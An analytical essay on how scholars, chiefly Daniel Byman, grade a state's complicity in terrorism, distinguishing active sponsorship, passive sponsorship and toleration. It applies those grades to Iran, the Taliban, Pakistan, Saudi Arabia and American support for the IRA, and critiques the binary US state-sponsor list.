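# Active sponsorship, passive sponsorship and toleration: grading a state's complicity in what others do on its territory

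## Why scholars grade a state's part in private violence

State sponsorship of terrorism is a government's support for a private group that attacks civilians for political ends. Some governments arm a group and help choose its targets, while others merely leave its fundraisers alone, so scholars of terrorism sort governments into grades. The two grades they use most often are active sponsorship, in which the government itself helps the group, and passive sponsorship, in which it knowingly lets other people help.

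The attacks of 11 September 2001 show why scholars need more than one grade of state complicity. The Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, gave al-Qaeda a haven. Al-Qaeda also took money from many Saudis without obstruction from Riyadh, recruited and raised funds in Germany with little interference, and planned operations in Malaysia. None of those three governments was a sponsor in the ordinary sense, and some were bitter enemies of al-Qaeda. Yet Daniel Byman, a Georgetown University political scientist who had worked on the staff of the commission that investigated the attacks, judged in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005) that their inaction did as much to make the attacks possible as the Afghan haven did, and possibly more.

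That judgement concerns effect, and it is open to dispute, since there is no obvious way to weigh a training camp against an unwatched bank account. It also has little bearing on blame. In *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, the same author, Byman (2008), called the Taliban the most aggressive and dangerous state sponsor of terrorism. The two statements are compatible because the grades rank governments by their conduct rather than by the size of the harm. A government can contribute a great deal to an attack through neglect and still deserve a lower grade than one that chose to help.

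Inaction has also come to matter more as open sponsorship has declined. *State-Sponsored Terrorism* (2014) divides the history into a peak in the 1970s and 1980s, an intermediate phase from 1990 to 2001 and a low phase after that, with fewer sponsors and less intense support at each step. Byman adds that many groups now fund themselves and that small arms are easy to buy. Such groups need a patron less than they need a place to operate undisturbed.

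Writers differ on whether "terrorism" includes violence by a state's own agents. According to the review of Byman's book *Deadly Connections* (2005) in *For reasons of state*, Byman keeps the word for violence by non-state groups against non-combatants, and treats similar acts by a state's own agents as covert acts of war. *Principles Governing State-Sponsored Terrorism* (2025), from the Israeli security institute INSS, discusses states that employ terrorism together with states that support it. The narrower usage works better for grading a state's part in private violence, because when the state's own officers plant the bomb, there is no other party's act for it to share in.

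### Four questions

The definitions that most of the later discussion builds on come from Byman (2005), in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, an article in the journal *Survival*. Active sponsorship there means "a deliberate regime decision to assist a terrorist group", often with arms, money, training or sanctuary. A regime is a passive sponsor if it knowingly lets a group raise money, recruit, shelter or otherwise flourish, gives the group no direct aid, and either could stop the help that others give or has chosen not to develop the capacity. Four questions fall out of these definitions:

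- Did the government decide to help the group?
- Did it know what was going on?
- Could it have stopped the activity?
- Did its own aid reach the group?

The questions about decision and aid usually have the same answer, but the answers differ when state money reaches a violent group by accident. Saudi Arabia supported religious and charitable work abroad for decades. Most of the charities' money probably went to humanitarian or missionary purposes, Byman writes, but terrorists diverted some of it. A diverted grant may buy the same rifles as a deliberate payment, so only the state's decision distinguishes them.

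A government can also want a group to prosper and help it by doing nothing. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Syria let jihadists and former Baathists organise on Syrian soil. Byman classes this as passive sponsorship despite the motive, because Syria helped by standing aside. In his scheme, a hostile purpose alone does not make a sponsor active. The case for this rule, which some readers will find lenient, is that aid leaves traces, such as a bank transfer, a shipment or a training camp, whereas an outsider must infer the purpose behind inaction from circumstances that usually also allow an innocent explanation.

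At the lower end of the scale, a state's grade depends on what it knew and what it was able to do. Byman's 2005 definition excludes Indonesia before 2001, whose government was unaware of significant support for al-Qaeda within its borders, and Spain, which fought Basque terrorism but could not end it. Governments therefore have an interest in claiming ignorance or incapacity. When Byman wrote in 2008, terrorist cells operated in both Yemen and Jordan, and he thought it hard to distinguish Yemen, which chose not to act, from Jordan, which had campaigned fiercely against the cells without eliminating them. He judges a claim of incapacity by effort, asking what the regime has done with the means it has and whether it has tried to acquire more. Effort is a better test than results, but applying it requires good intelligence about a government that may only be pretending to try.

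Put together, the answers give four grades.

| Grade | Did it decide to help? | Did it know? | Could it have stopped the activity? | Did its own aid reach the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sponsorship | Yes | Yes | Usually, but the grade does not depend on it | Yes |
| Passive sponsorship | Not with aid of its own, though it may have chosen to stand aside | Yes | Yes, or it chose not to become able to | Not by its decision; the group gains from others |
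| Toleration short of sponsorship | Not with aid of its own, though it may have chosen to stand aside | Yes | Either it could not, or the group gained little that was worth stopping | No |
| Failure to stop | No | No, or it knew and tried to act | No, for want of knowledge or means | No |

Toleration is hard to grade because, taken broadly, the word covers any knowing non-interference, including the kind that amounts to passive sponsorship. The four questions therefore need a fifth: what did the group gain from being left alone? A government that knowingly lets a dozen exiles from a militant movement print a newspaper in its capital is tolerating them. If it also knows that they raise money for weapons, and does nothing even though its police could stop the fundraising in a week, it is a passive sponsor.

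Byman has changed where he draws the lower boundary. His 2008 paper defines passive sponsorship as deliberate inaction that lets terrorist groups flourish, but then lists "unconcern or ignorance" and "incapacity" among its types, which his 2005 article had largely excluded. The longer list is useful for mapping where terrorists can shelter, but it is too broad to measure complicity, because a government is not helping a group if it is losing a fight against it or genuinely does not know it is there.

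All four questions simplify by treating the government as a single decision-maker. Byman distinguishes the central leadership from bureaucracies that act on their own and from powerful social actors such as religious foundations or rich individuals. Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, is the standard example of a hard case. William Milam, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, held that President Pervez Musharraf had the ISI firmly under his control, while other observers believed that some of its officers dealt with jihadists without his approval. The answer to "did it decide?" can therefore depend on whose decision counts. Byman also allows for leaders who choose not to know what their subordinates are doing, which does little to excuse them.

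### The trouble with a yes-or-no label

The best-known official judgement of states' complicity in terrorism is the United States' list of state sponsors, which a country is either on or off. The Washington Examiner's *Playing politics with terrorist designations defeats their purpose*, an opinion piece, traces the list to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which empowered the State Department to designate sponsors. The first four were Syria, Iraq, Libya and South Yemen. To designate a country, which brings automatic sanctions, the Secretary of State must determine that its government has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". Inkstick's *It's Time for the US to Ditch Terrorism Designations Altogether*, a commentary, objects that this test leaves "support" and "terrorism" undefined.

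By 2008 the US list of state sponsors of terrorism consisted of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Byman thought it included states that didn't belong and omitted others that did. Cuba and North Korea had done almost nothing to support terrorism for years, and the Bush administration was praising Sudan as a "strong partner in the War on Terror" while keeping it on the list. Pakistan, in his view perhaps the world's most active sponsor, was missing. He also complained that the list grouped Iran with Syria, although the scale of their activities was quite different, and that it ignored passive sponsors. Countries could hardly get off it, he argued, and gained little from partial improvement.

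Removing Cuba from the list and adding Pakistan would fix some of these problems, but Byman's main objection was to the binary form, which he called inherently flawed. A government that halves its support for a group still counts as a sponsor and gets no credit, yet many governments were never likely to do more than that. He wanted a definition that covered both "errors of commission", such as arming and training, and "errors of omission", such as an unwillingness to stop fundraising and recruitment. He also suggested a separate public list of passive sponsors, modelled on Transparency International's corruption index, which carries no penalty and relies on embarrassment. Penalties would follow only if diplomacy and shame failed, beginning with symbolic ones such as travel bans on a regime's leaders.

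The strongest practical argument for grading is that it helps governments choose the right remedy. Passive sponsors are often allies of the state complaining about them, as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were of the United States, which rules out air strikes. Pressure can also push a frightened government towards the militants to shore up its support at home. If the obstacle is a lack of trained investigators, money and instructors will do more good than threats. According to a review of *Deadly Connections* in Middle East Quarterly, one of Byman's most important points is that a single category for every kind of state involvement hides states' different motives, and no one can design an effective response without understanding them.

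The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, when the other members were Iran, Sudan and Syria. In *Putting the North Korea terrorism designation in context*, Byman again criticized the list's binary form, in which a state is either on or off. He warned that the list as it stood fostered the perception that being an enemy of the United States is what counts, whether or not a government truly sponsors terrorism.

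*Understanding, and Misunderstanding, State Sponsorship of Terrorism* (Byman, 2022) goes further and proposes splitting the single judgement into several. Officials would identify the criteria that go into sponsorship and assess states on each, in effect creating several lists. They would assess the use of terrorism in war separately from violence by a state's own clandestine agents, a criterion that Byman regards as problematic. They would also assess the various forms of passive support, because state passivity is often vital to jihadists and white supremacists, whom he ranks among the greatest terrorist dangers of the day.

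Several lists would still require yes-or-no decisions, because sanctions either apply or they don't, and a law that imposes them needs a threshold. The proposal would add thresholds, so that a finding about fundraising could carry a consequence fitted to fundraising. A second difficulty is that an honest list of omissions would be long and would include the country that keeps it, as Byman's own examples show. In the 1980s France let Middle Eastern groups and Basque separatists operate with impunity. Until 1997 the United States allowed an umbrella group for the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed opposition movement from Iran, to lobby on its soil. Canada and the United Kingdom barely interfered with fundraising for the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. I think this is a reason to grade omissions on their own scale rather than add them to the existing list, where they would be treated as equivalent to arming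 Hezbollah.

Governments may not want such precision, because a vague standard lets officials spare friendly states. Byman's 2022 article concludes that the flaws in the American list are "as much by design as" by accident, which makes reform especially difficult.

### A grade describes a relation

Pakistan also shows why a single grade, however fine the scale, doesn't fit a whole country. In 2008 Byman found that it actively backed some groups, kept up contacts with others, deliberately ignored still others, and lacked the capacity to suppress some radicals it opposed. Its grade therefore depends on the group in question. According to *For reasons of state*, Byman's book classes Pakistan as an active sponsor of the groups fighting for Kashmir and a passive sponsor of al-Qaeda.

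The appendix to the 2008 paper follows this logic by pairing a state or region with a particular group or movement in each row. Its columns run from incapacity through unconcern, toleration, contact and coordination up to control. Iran takes up seven rows, Syria five, Pakistan four and Lebanon three. The Lebanese state was especially weak. Its army took considerable casualties in 2007 to put down Fatah al-Islam, a Sunni jihadist group with little support in the country, yet it could not have disarmed Hezbollah, the Shia movement that controlled much of the south, even if the government had ordered it to. A state's capacity therefore depends on the group it faces, and the group's popularity helps determine whether the state can suppress it.

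A state's grade can also change. Saudi Arabia tolerated much jihadist fundraising before 2001 and became less tolerant under American pressure. In May 2003, attackers struck residential compounds inside the kingdom and killed 34 people. Saudi officials then tightened control of charities and informal money transfers, published the names and photographs of wanted men, and began to build the investigative capacity they had lacked. Two years later, Byman judged that the kingdom had gone from a major passive sponsor to a regime committed to crushing terrorism, although some private money almost certainly still got through.

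## When a state itself helps: active sponsorship

Before September 2001 the Saudi government let private citizens raise money for al-Qaeda but did not itself aid the organisation, while Iran armed, trained and paid Hezbollah. Iran was the active sponsor because it deliberately chose to help. Byman (2005), in *Deadly Connections*, defines state sponsorship as "a government's intentional assistance" that helps a terrorist group use violence, strengthen its political activities or keep its organisation going. On this definition a government that pays the rent on a group's headquarters is a sponsor, even if none of its money buys explosives. The decision has to be the government's, so an official who helps militants makes his state a sponsor only if he acts for the country's leaders.

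### What each form of aid adds

Byman sorts aid into six categories and counts how often states gave each to terrorist groups after the Cold War. Training and operational help appears 30 times, as does the category of money, arms and logistics. Sanctuary appears 27 times, diplomatic backing 16, ideological direction 11 and help with organising 8.

Money matters more for supporting a group's members than for carrying out attacks. The truck bomb used against the World Trade Center in 1993 cost only $400. But members who don't have to earn a living can spend their time training and planning, and a group that pays well and looks after its members' families attracts recruits who would otherwise join its rivals. Arms from a state matter less than they once did because groups can buy weapons on the international market, though they still matter in heavily policed places. In the 1980s Libya shipped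 tons of weapons to the Provisional IRA, which had for years relied on smuggling a dozen or so machine guns from the United States.

Training teaches students and labourers to handle explosives and notice when someone is following them. States help with organising less often, but that help can decide whether a young group survives. Byman cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of terrorist groups do not survive their first year, and a state can teach a group secrecy and cell structure before it makes fatal mistakes. A state can also force quarrelling factions together, as Iran did in 1988 when it helped merge eight small Afghan Shia groups into one party. Diplomatic backing brings recognition. By the end of the 1970s, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had diplomatic relations with more states than Israel had.

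Sanctuary protects a group's leaders from its enemies. Turkish forces repeatedly devastated the ranks of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) inside Turkey, but its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, lived in Syria and could keep directing operations from there. Attacking such a haven often means risking war with the host. Charters (2006), in a review of Daniel Byman's *Deadly Connections*, concludes from the book's cases that funding is the most important form of support, but that sanctuary allows groups to become more powerful. The relative importance of the two probably depends on the group's position, because a movement that already controls territory needs a foreign haven less than a group hunted by the police does.

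The evidence on whether sponsorship makes groups deadlier is mixed. Byman cites Chris Quillen's study of mass-casualty bombers, which found state-sponsored terrorists more able and more willing to kill in large numbers. Berkowitz (2018), in *Dangerous Delegation*, cites statistical work that found sponsored groups cause fewer deaths on average and are more likely to negotiate. Both findings could be right, because Quillen studied the worst attacks, which demand skill and preparation, while an average also reflects the attacks that a cautious sponsor discouraged.

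### Six types of state, two measures

Byman's book also sorts the states themselves into six types. Only the first four rows of the table are active sponsors.

| Type | Byman's example | Commitment to the group | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supporter | Iran and Hezbollah | High | Has a great deal to give |
| Weak supporter | The Taliban and al-Qaeda | High | Has little to give |
| Lukewarm supporter | Iran and radical Shia groups in the Persian Gulf after 1996 | Favours the cause, does little for it | Not part of the type |
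| Antagonistic supporter | Syria and Yasser Arafat's Fatah | Aids the group but tries to control it or weaken its cause | Not part of the type |
| Passive supporter | Saudi Arabia and jihadist fundraisers before September 2001 | Gives no direct aid, knowingly looks away | Not part of the type |
| Unwilling host | Lebanon and Palestinian militants in the early 1970s | Opposed | Too weak to stop the group |

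The labels, which run from strong to unwilling, combine two measures, commitment and capability, in what looks like a single scale. A weak supporter may send a group little because it is poor, and a lukewarm one may send just as little because it doesn't much care. The difference may hardly matter to an intelligence service estimating how dangerous the group will become, but it matters a lot for judging complicity, since a poor government that gives all it can is more committed than a rich one that sends a token amount. Calling the Taliban a "weak" supporter therefore describes their resources and not their guilt.

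Capability can mean the ability to help a group or the ability to suppress it. Byman observes that helping usually takes far less. A regime needs only territory to offer a haven, but it may need an army to close one. Thus the Taliban were among the world's most active supporters of terrorism, while the Philippine government, stronger by most measures, could not shut down the groups it was fighting. Lack of capacity helps to excuse the Philippines because its government was trying to suppress those groups, but it does not excuse the Taliban, who had chosen to help.

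### Helping and controlling

The antagonistic type involves how far the sponsor directs the group, which neither measure captures. In his 2008 paper Byman distinguishes three degrees of direction. States control a few groups, such as al-Sa'iqa, a Palestinian organisation that Syria created to undermine Arafat. More often a state coordinates with a group that has its own agenda. The loosest relation is contact, in which a state keeps a channel open in case it becomes useful, as Iran reportedly did with a range of Sunni jihadists.

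Byman lists contact under active sponsorship, which is hard to reconcile with his own definition. A government that talks to militants without giving them anything has not assisted them, and if talking were enough, every mediator would be a sponsor. Control is too strict a test of sponsorship, though people often treat it as the real one. Very few states would meet it, because most sponsors fund groups that they cannot fully command, and there is a well-developed explanation of why they do. Lawyers do ask about control, but to decide whether the group's acts count as the state's own.

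Byman and Kreps (2010), in *Agents of Destruction?*, applied principal–agent analysis to state-sponsored terrorism. Political scientists had used this theory mainly to study lawful institutions, for instance how a legislature delegates work to a bureaucracy. The principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. The two never want exactly the same thing, and the agent knows more about its own conduct than the principal does. Byman and Kreps hoped to find weak points in relations between states and terrorist groups that counterterrorism officials could exploit.

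Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, applies the same logic to states that back rebels. A government in a dispute with another state can do nothing, attack with its own forces, or get someone else to fight. Backing rebels spares it casualties and discontent at home. Rebels know the terrain, and the local population is more likely to accept them than a foreign army. The state's role also stays partly hidden, so other governments condemn it less. Byman and Kreps, as Berkowitz summarises them, add that terrorist groups can strike across borders, which gives even a militarily weak sponsor a credible threat. None of these benefits requires full command, and a sponsor that commanded openly would lose the benefit of concealment.

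A state that sponsors a group loses control over what is done with its support. It may choose an incompetent or insincere group because it cannot see the group's real qualities beforehand, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once sponsored, the group may spend the money on itself, attack the wrong targets or turn on its patron, which Salehyan calls agency slack. Jordan hosted and supported Palestinian fighters in the 1960s. They raided Israel without permission, which brought reprisals on Jordan, and then set up checkpoints and collected "taxes" as though they were the government. In September 1970, after one faction landed hijacked airliners in the country, the army moved to expel the fighters.

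Sponsors know these risks and try to limit them. Salehyan describes three kinds of tool:

- Screening. Cuba sent Che Guevara to work with the Congolese rebel Laurent Kabila in the mid-1960s, and Guevara advised against supporting him.
- Monitoring. A state can place advisers in the group's units, or wait for civilians and aid organisations to complain.
- Sanctions. A state can cut off supplies or expel the group, provided that the threat is believable.

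A sponsor may give a group enough support to survive but too little to win, because a group that could win alone would no longer fear the sponsor's threat to cut off support. The sponsor may also be content with a long, low-level war that drains its rival.

A sponsor also has reason to restrain the group because it fears retaliation: a massacre could lead the victim state to bomb the sponsor's capital. Middle East Quarterly's *Deadly Connections* (2009), a review of Byman's book, notes that state support may even make a group less likely to use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A sponsor that wants concessions in return for ending the violence must be able to end it, or its rival has no reason to concede anything. Salehyan's sponsors therefore need enough control to stop the group, though they do not need enough to plan its operations.

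This kind of delegation is common, at least to rebel groups. Salehyan reports that, in a data set of 285 rebel groups active since 1945, 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link to a foreign patron and another 30 had an alleged one. Many of those groups rarely or never used terrorism, so the figures can't be used to count state sponsors of terrorism.

A government cannot avoid the active grade by pointing out that the group disobeyed, since disobedience is a known risk of hiring others to fight. A sponsor that persuades its group to stop bombing embassies deserves some credit, but it has also shown that it had influence over the group during the years of bombings.

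### Iran, the Taliban and Pakistan

Iran's relations with Hezbollah come closest to the textbook case of active sponsorship. After Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, Tehran sent 1,000 Revolutionary Guards to the Bekaa valley. The force peaked at 1,500 and later settled at 300 to 500. According to Byman's book, the Guards worked with Iranian diplomats, Iranian intelligence and Syrian officials to build Hezbollah out of small Shia organisations, partly to rival Amal, the leading Shia movement, which had refused Iranian guidance. Byman counts Hezbollah among the few groups that received all six forms of aid. In return, Hezbollah helped Iran kill dissidents in Europe and, he writes, worked with Iran to bomb the Israeli embassy in Argentina in 1992, killing 29 people.

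Iran's control over Hezbollah loosened as the group acquired its own income and military skill. By 2008 Byman called the relationship "more partner than proxy", though Hezbollah still benefited greatly from Iranian weapons and money. Iran also had a restraining influence. While Tehran was trying to improve its reputation in Europe and the Middle East, Hezbollah cut back attacks abroad and concentrated on driving Israel out of southern Lebanon. If complicity were graded by control, Iran's grade would have fallen as Hezbollah grew more independent. That would be perverse, because Iran's help was a large part of what had made the group strong enough to act independently.

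The Taliban's relationship with al-Qaeda was nearly the opposite. According to Byman's book, the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda partly because they sympathised with its ideology and partly because they wanted help against the Northern Alliance, their opponents in Afghanistan's civil war. Al-Qaeda supplied money and fighters, and Charters writes that the relationship became so unbalanced "that the roles became reversed". The Taliban depended on al-Qaeda too much to abandon it, even when its attacks on the United States put them in danger. This case fits poorly with principal–agent analysis, which assumes that the state holds the resources and can threaten to withdraw them. Much of the money and some of the fighting power belonged to the supposed agent, so carrying out a threat to abandon it would have hurt the Taliban as well.

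The Taliban count as active sponsors, even though al-Qaeda was, if anything, the stronger party. A defender might say that they could not evict al-Qaeda and so never really decided to keep it. Their dependence is a weak excuse, since they took al-Qaeda's help knowing who was offering it, and Charters doubts that they wanted to be rid of the group in any case. The defence would be stronger for a host that had tried to expel its guest. Lebanon's government attacked the Palestinian militants on its soil in the early 1970s, failed, and had to put up with them, and Byman counts it as a victim. The Taliban made no comparable attempt.

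Pakistan used the groups fighting in Kashmir to tie down hundreds of thousands of Indian soldiers. It gave them money, weapons, training and camps. Kashmiri nationalism conflicted with Pakistan's claim to the territory, so Islamabad pushed the movement towards an Islamic radicalism that stressed what Kashmir and Pakistan had in common. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front, a secular group, tried to balance Islamabad's interests against the wishes of its Kashmiri constituents. Although the Front was initially stronger than its Islamist rivals, Pakistan backed them and, in Byman's account, destroyed the Front.

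That history fits two of the six types. Pakistan was a strong supporter of particular organisations and antagonistic towards some Kashmiris' fight for independence. The favoured groups became more lethal while the movement as a whole grew weaker, partly because Kashmiris came to see the fighters as Pakistan's proxies. Pakistan could also restrain the groups, and did so under American pressure and when all-out war with India looked possible. The bans that followed the September 2001 attacks were much less convincing. Byman reported in 2008 that Lashkar-e-Taiba, one of the banned groups, still ran a huge charity, hundreds of schools and hundreds of offices.

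### Paying for the clinic

Suppose a government openly funds an organisation's schools and clinics but refuses to pay for anything military, while the organisation fights a war and sometimes kills civilians. Is the government an active sponsor?

The usual argument for treating aid to a movement's civilian work as active sponsorship is that money is interchangeable. Suppose a movement raises $10 million a year and spends $6 million on clinics and $4 million on fighters. If a foreign government pays for the clinics, the movement can keep them open and spend all $10 million on fighters. An audit of the clinics would not reveal this, because the foreign money would all have been spent on them.

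The arithmetic holds only if the movement would have paid for the clinics itself. If it had planned to spend only $1 million on them, the grant would free at most $1 million, and the other $5 million would buy medical care that nobody would otherwise have received. The grant would free even less if some of the movement's own income came from donors who insist that it go to medical work. Taken to its limit, the argument would also count a United Nations agency that vaccinates children in the movement's territory as a sponsor of terrorism, because the agency relieves the movement of an expense, and few people would accept that conclusion.

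Because money is interchangeable, welfare grants can pay for violence indirectly, but how much they pay depends on the movement's budget, which outsiders rarely know. Byman's book gives a stronger reason for concern, which is that welfare services win recruits and loyalty. Hezbollah and the Kashmiri group Hizb-ul-Mujahideen used Iranian and Pakistani money to care for fighters' families and build networks, and this helped them outpace their rivals. A clinic that carries the movement's name can strengthen it even if the grant frees no money. The budget argument also applies to the UN's vaccinations, but this one does not, because patients do not credit the movement with work that a neutral agency does in its own name.

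Under Byman's definition, the government in the example is an active sponsor. It has decided to assist the organisation, it knows that the organisation fights, and its help sustains the organisation's political standing. The aid adds less to the organisation's capacity to kill than rifles or a training camp would, so a lighter penalty could be reasonable. The government would not be an active sponsor if it instead paid a hospital in the same town whose staff treat anyone and answer to nobody in the movement. The movement might still benefit a little, but the government would not have decided to assist it.

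A donor may also have a good motive, such as drawing the organisation's leaders away from violence by strengthening its civilian side. Byman finds that state influence sometimes moderates a group, and Saudi Arabia aided Palestinian radicals partly to buy them off. A good motive may reduce the blame and even justify the policy, but the donor is still an active sponsor, because the grade depends on what a government knowingly gave and to whom. For the same reason, Syria's hostile motive in 2003 did not place it in the active grade.

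## When a state knowingly lets others help: passive sponsorship

A passive sponsor knows that others in the country, such as a charity, a rich donor or an emigrant community, are helping a group, and does nothing to stop them. It either has the capacity to stop them or has chosen not to develop it. Byman lists this knowledge and capacity as two of the three characteristics of passive support. The third is that the helpers are often political parties, wealthy merchants or others with no formal affiliation to the government.

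To be a passive sponsor, a government must know about the activity but need not understand the danger. In the longer version of the study, published in February 2005, Byman puts governments that misjudge the threat at the low end of passive support. He puts governments that know a group well and could crush it, but do not, at the high end. A government that knows a charity is paying militants but wrongly thinks them harmless is therefore still a passive sponsor.

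The condition about capacity excludes states too weak to confront the group, such as Somalia. Its second half, about choosing not to develop the capacity, prevents a government from escaping the grade by keeping its police weak. The best illustration is Greece, a fourth case that the longer study includes and the later article leaves out. A Marxist group called November 17, which probably had only dozens of members, committed more than 100 attacks between 1975 and 2002, including at least 23 murders. The police caught no members until 2002. Greece had emerged in 1974 from a military dictatorship whose security services had hunted dissidents, and its new politicians kept those services divided and ineffective so that they could not threaten democracy again.

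That was a respectable reason for having weak police. Reasons do not matter under Byman's definition, so Greece still counts as a passive sponsor, and its grade is based on choices that earlier governments had made. The case fits the idea of third-party help less well, because although many Greeks sympathised with November 17, the study describes no network of donors or gun-runners that Athens left alone. Greece's main failure was not pursuing November 17 itself.

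In the definition, helpers "often" lack a formal tie to the government, so having one does not rule out passive sponsorship. Saudi government ministers supervised al-Haramayn, one of the largest Saudi charities, and the state funded it for many years. Saudi embassies also helped coordinate charities' work abroad. Byman still treats the Saudi case as passive because the government was paying for missionary and relief work and had not decided to aid al-Qaeda. The ties do bear on what the government knew, since a ministry that oversees a charity's work cannot easily claim ignorance of where its money goes.

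### Saudi money

Saudi Arabia contributed to al-Qaeda mainly through its citizens' money. By Byman's figures, Saudis spent an estimated $70 billion from 1975 onwards on spreading Wahhabism, the kingdom's puritanical form of Islam, through mosques, schools and Islamic centres abroad. Most charitable money probably went where the donors intended, but the CIA found that a third of the Muslim charities in the Balkans had helped terrorist groups. A charity could also help al-Qaeda without any of its money being diverted, by giving an operative a legitimate job and a way into the local community.

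The royal family had little wish to interfere. It drew its legitimacy from religion, and many Saudis admired the fighters in Chechnya, Kashmir and Palestine. After detaining militants in 1993 and 1994 and pushing senior clerics into retirement, officials also believed they had eliminated al-Qaeda inside the kingdom. They were poorly equipped to trace money, because Saudi Arabia did not oversee its charities and, since its citizens paid no taxes, the state often lacked the basic financial records that investigators need. These weaknesses were well known, but the government made few efforts to fix them before September 2001. The United States shares some of the blame because, according to the 9/11 Commission, it often gave the Saudis too little information to act against particular charities.

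Some critics think the Saudi government did much more than look away. The analyst Simon Henderson claims that after a 1995 bombing in Riyadh killed five Americans and two Indians, two senior Saudi ministers paid Osama bin Laden to leave the kingdom alone. If he is right, Saudi Arabia was an active sponsor, though under threat, because it chose to give al-Qaeda its own money. Byman is sceptical because people who make this claim offer almost no specifics, and because there are many reports that the Saudis tried to kill bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the government as an institution, or its senior officials, had funded al-Qaeda. But Riyadh did pay protection money to Palestinian groups, so the charge is not outlandish.

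The Saudi crackdown that followed the bombings of May 2003 went well beyond what American pressure had achieved since 2001. In the twenty months before the bombings, the Saudis had cooperated more with Washington but had not carried out many of the steps they had promised against terrorist financing. Afterward they arrested between 200 and 500 militants and found a large, well-armed network. Clerics whom bin Laden had once praised condemned the bombings, which made it easier for the government to act. A second attack, in November 2003, killed 17 people, most of them Arabs, and won little sympathy even from Saudis who might have approved of killing Westerners.

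### Pakistan's useful guests

Pakistan helped al-Qaeda as a by-product of helping other groups. It backed militants in Kashmir and the Taliban in Afghanistan, and let both work with al-Qaeda, which made them stronger. Before September 2001, al-Qaeda ran at least five camps for fighters going to Kashmir. It also trained men for the Taliban's war against the Northern Alliance and gave the Taliban between $10 million and $20 million a year, according to the 9/11 Commission, perhaps two-thirds of the Taliban's budget. Byman's main text puts the sum higher, at twice the official budget. Pakistan wanted a friendly government in Kabul and a stronger insurgency against India, and al-Qaeda's money and training served both aims at no cost to the Pakistani treasury.

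Byman grades Pakistan as a passive sponsor of al-Qaeda, but some of his evidence doesn't fit that grade. He writes that the Pakistani government worked with the Taliban and al-Qaeda to send foreign fighters to Kashmir, and that officials may have dealt with al-Qaeda directly. A government that helps a group move fighters is doing more than letting it operate. The passive grade could still fit if al-Qaeda was helping Pakistan and Pakistan gave nothing in return, but the arrangement also brought al-Qaeda manpower and freedom to operate. Pakistan was probably near the upper limit of passive sponsorship and may at times have crossed into active sponsorship.

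After September 2001 Pakistan had much to lose by continuing its passive sponsorship. Angering Washington could push the United States permanently towards India and wreck Pakistan's weak economy. Pakistan could also expect a great deal of money if it cooperated, and the United States pledged $3 billion in security and development aid and waived many of the sanctions it had imposed over Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistani officials then helped to capture senior al-Qaeda figures, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September attacks. Al-Qaeda responded by trying to kill President Musharraf, and after each attempt he tried harder to suppress it.

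Musharraf was much less willing to give up the Kashmiri groups. Pakistan released many of the radicals it had arrested, and his 2002 promise to hold the militants back lasted two months. Al-Qaeda also benefited, because the people and institutions that supported the war in Kashmir were the same ones that had worked with al-Qaeda. Active support for one group can therefore sustain passive support for another, even after the government has sincerely turned against the second.

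### American guns for the IRA

Americans helped to arm the Provisional IRA, the group that fought from 1969 to end British rule in Northern Ireland, while their government was one of Britain's closest allies. The best-known fundraiser was the Irish Northern Aid Committee (NORAID), which collected private donations in the United States. Byman estimates that it raised between $3 million and $5 million for the IRA but does not say over how many years. NORAID stressed its help for widows and children, but in the 1970s its support for prisoners' families freed almost £200,000 a year that the IRA could spend on arms.

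Most of the gun-running went through less visible channels. American sympathisers supplied several hundred weapons a year, when the IRA had perhaps 500 full-time fighters in the 1970s and between 200 and 300 in the 1980s. Even so small a force needed that many because the British kept seizing its weapons. One supplier, George Harrison, worked from lists that the IRA brought him and acquired perhaps 2,500 guns and a million rounds of ammunition. Until large Libyan shipments arrived in the 1980s, perhaps 80 percent of the IRA's weapons came from the United States. NORAID also found jobs and new identities for fugitives.

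The FBI ignored the IRA's American activities for part of the 1970s. When it did investigate some of NORAID's work, a few branches collapsed, which suggests that even modest attention had an effect. Politics explains much of the inaction. More than 40 million Americans claimed some Irish ancestry. Only about ten million had it on both sides of the family, and half of those with an Irish heritage were Protestant, but the Catholics were well organised and concentrated in the north-east. Many of these Catholics lived in the constituency of Thomas O'Neill, Speaker of the House, who often denounced the IRA but pressed the British to meet the demands of republican prisoners on hunger strike.

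American law was the other obstacle. It allowed some fundraising for widows and dependants, even where the money indirectly helped the IRA. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that officials could not lawfully deter such fundraising even if the money would eventually pay for terrorism. A judge refused to extradite an IRA man who had killed a British soldier, because extradition law exempted political offences.

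Byman counts these limits as a lack of capacity, but this is only partly convincing. The government could change some of them, and in May 1986 President Reagan helped to get a treaty through the Senate that removed violent acts from the political exemption. Constitutional protection of speech is much harder to change, and a democracy has good reason to keep it. But free speech did not protect people who smuggled rifles, and the authorities broke up Harrison's network and several others in the early 1980s, after more than a decade of gun smuggling. The guns are therefore stronger grounds for the passive grade than the donations.

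The importance of the American help is disputed. J. Bowyer Bell, a historian of the IRA, thought that governments overestimated the diaspora's money, which he called "never crucial". The IRA earned significantly more from crime in Northern Ireland. The weapons are better evidence that the American help mattered, especially in the early 1970s, when the new organisation was trying to establish itself.

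### Why governments look away

Byman finds three causes of passive support, which often combine: domestic sympathy for the group, a belief that it poses little threat to the host, and a sense that the host has little to lose by doing nothing. Sympathy for a cause rarely means approval of its methods. Many Irish-Americans opposed violence but wanted a united Ireland, and donors who care about a cause tend to ask few questions when asked for money. Politicians then find that any action against the violent minority looks like an attack on the cause. Middle East Quarterly treats this as the usual explanation of passive support.

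Byman words the belief about threat too loosely, at least for Saudi Arabia. He says that the royal family thought the danger from al-Qaeda was limited, but also that it feared confronting the group would increase the danger. These beliefs are compatible if the family was judging how dangerous al-Qaeda would be when left alone. A government can think that a group is capable of killing its ministers and still expect it to strike elsewhere as long as nobody provokes it.

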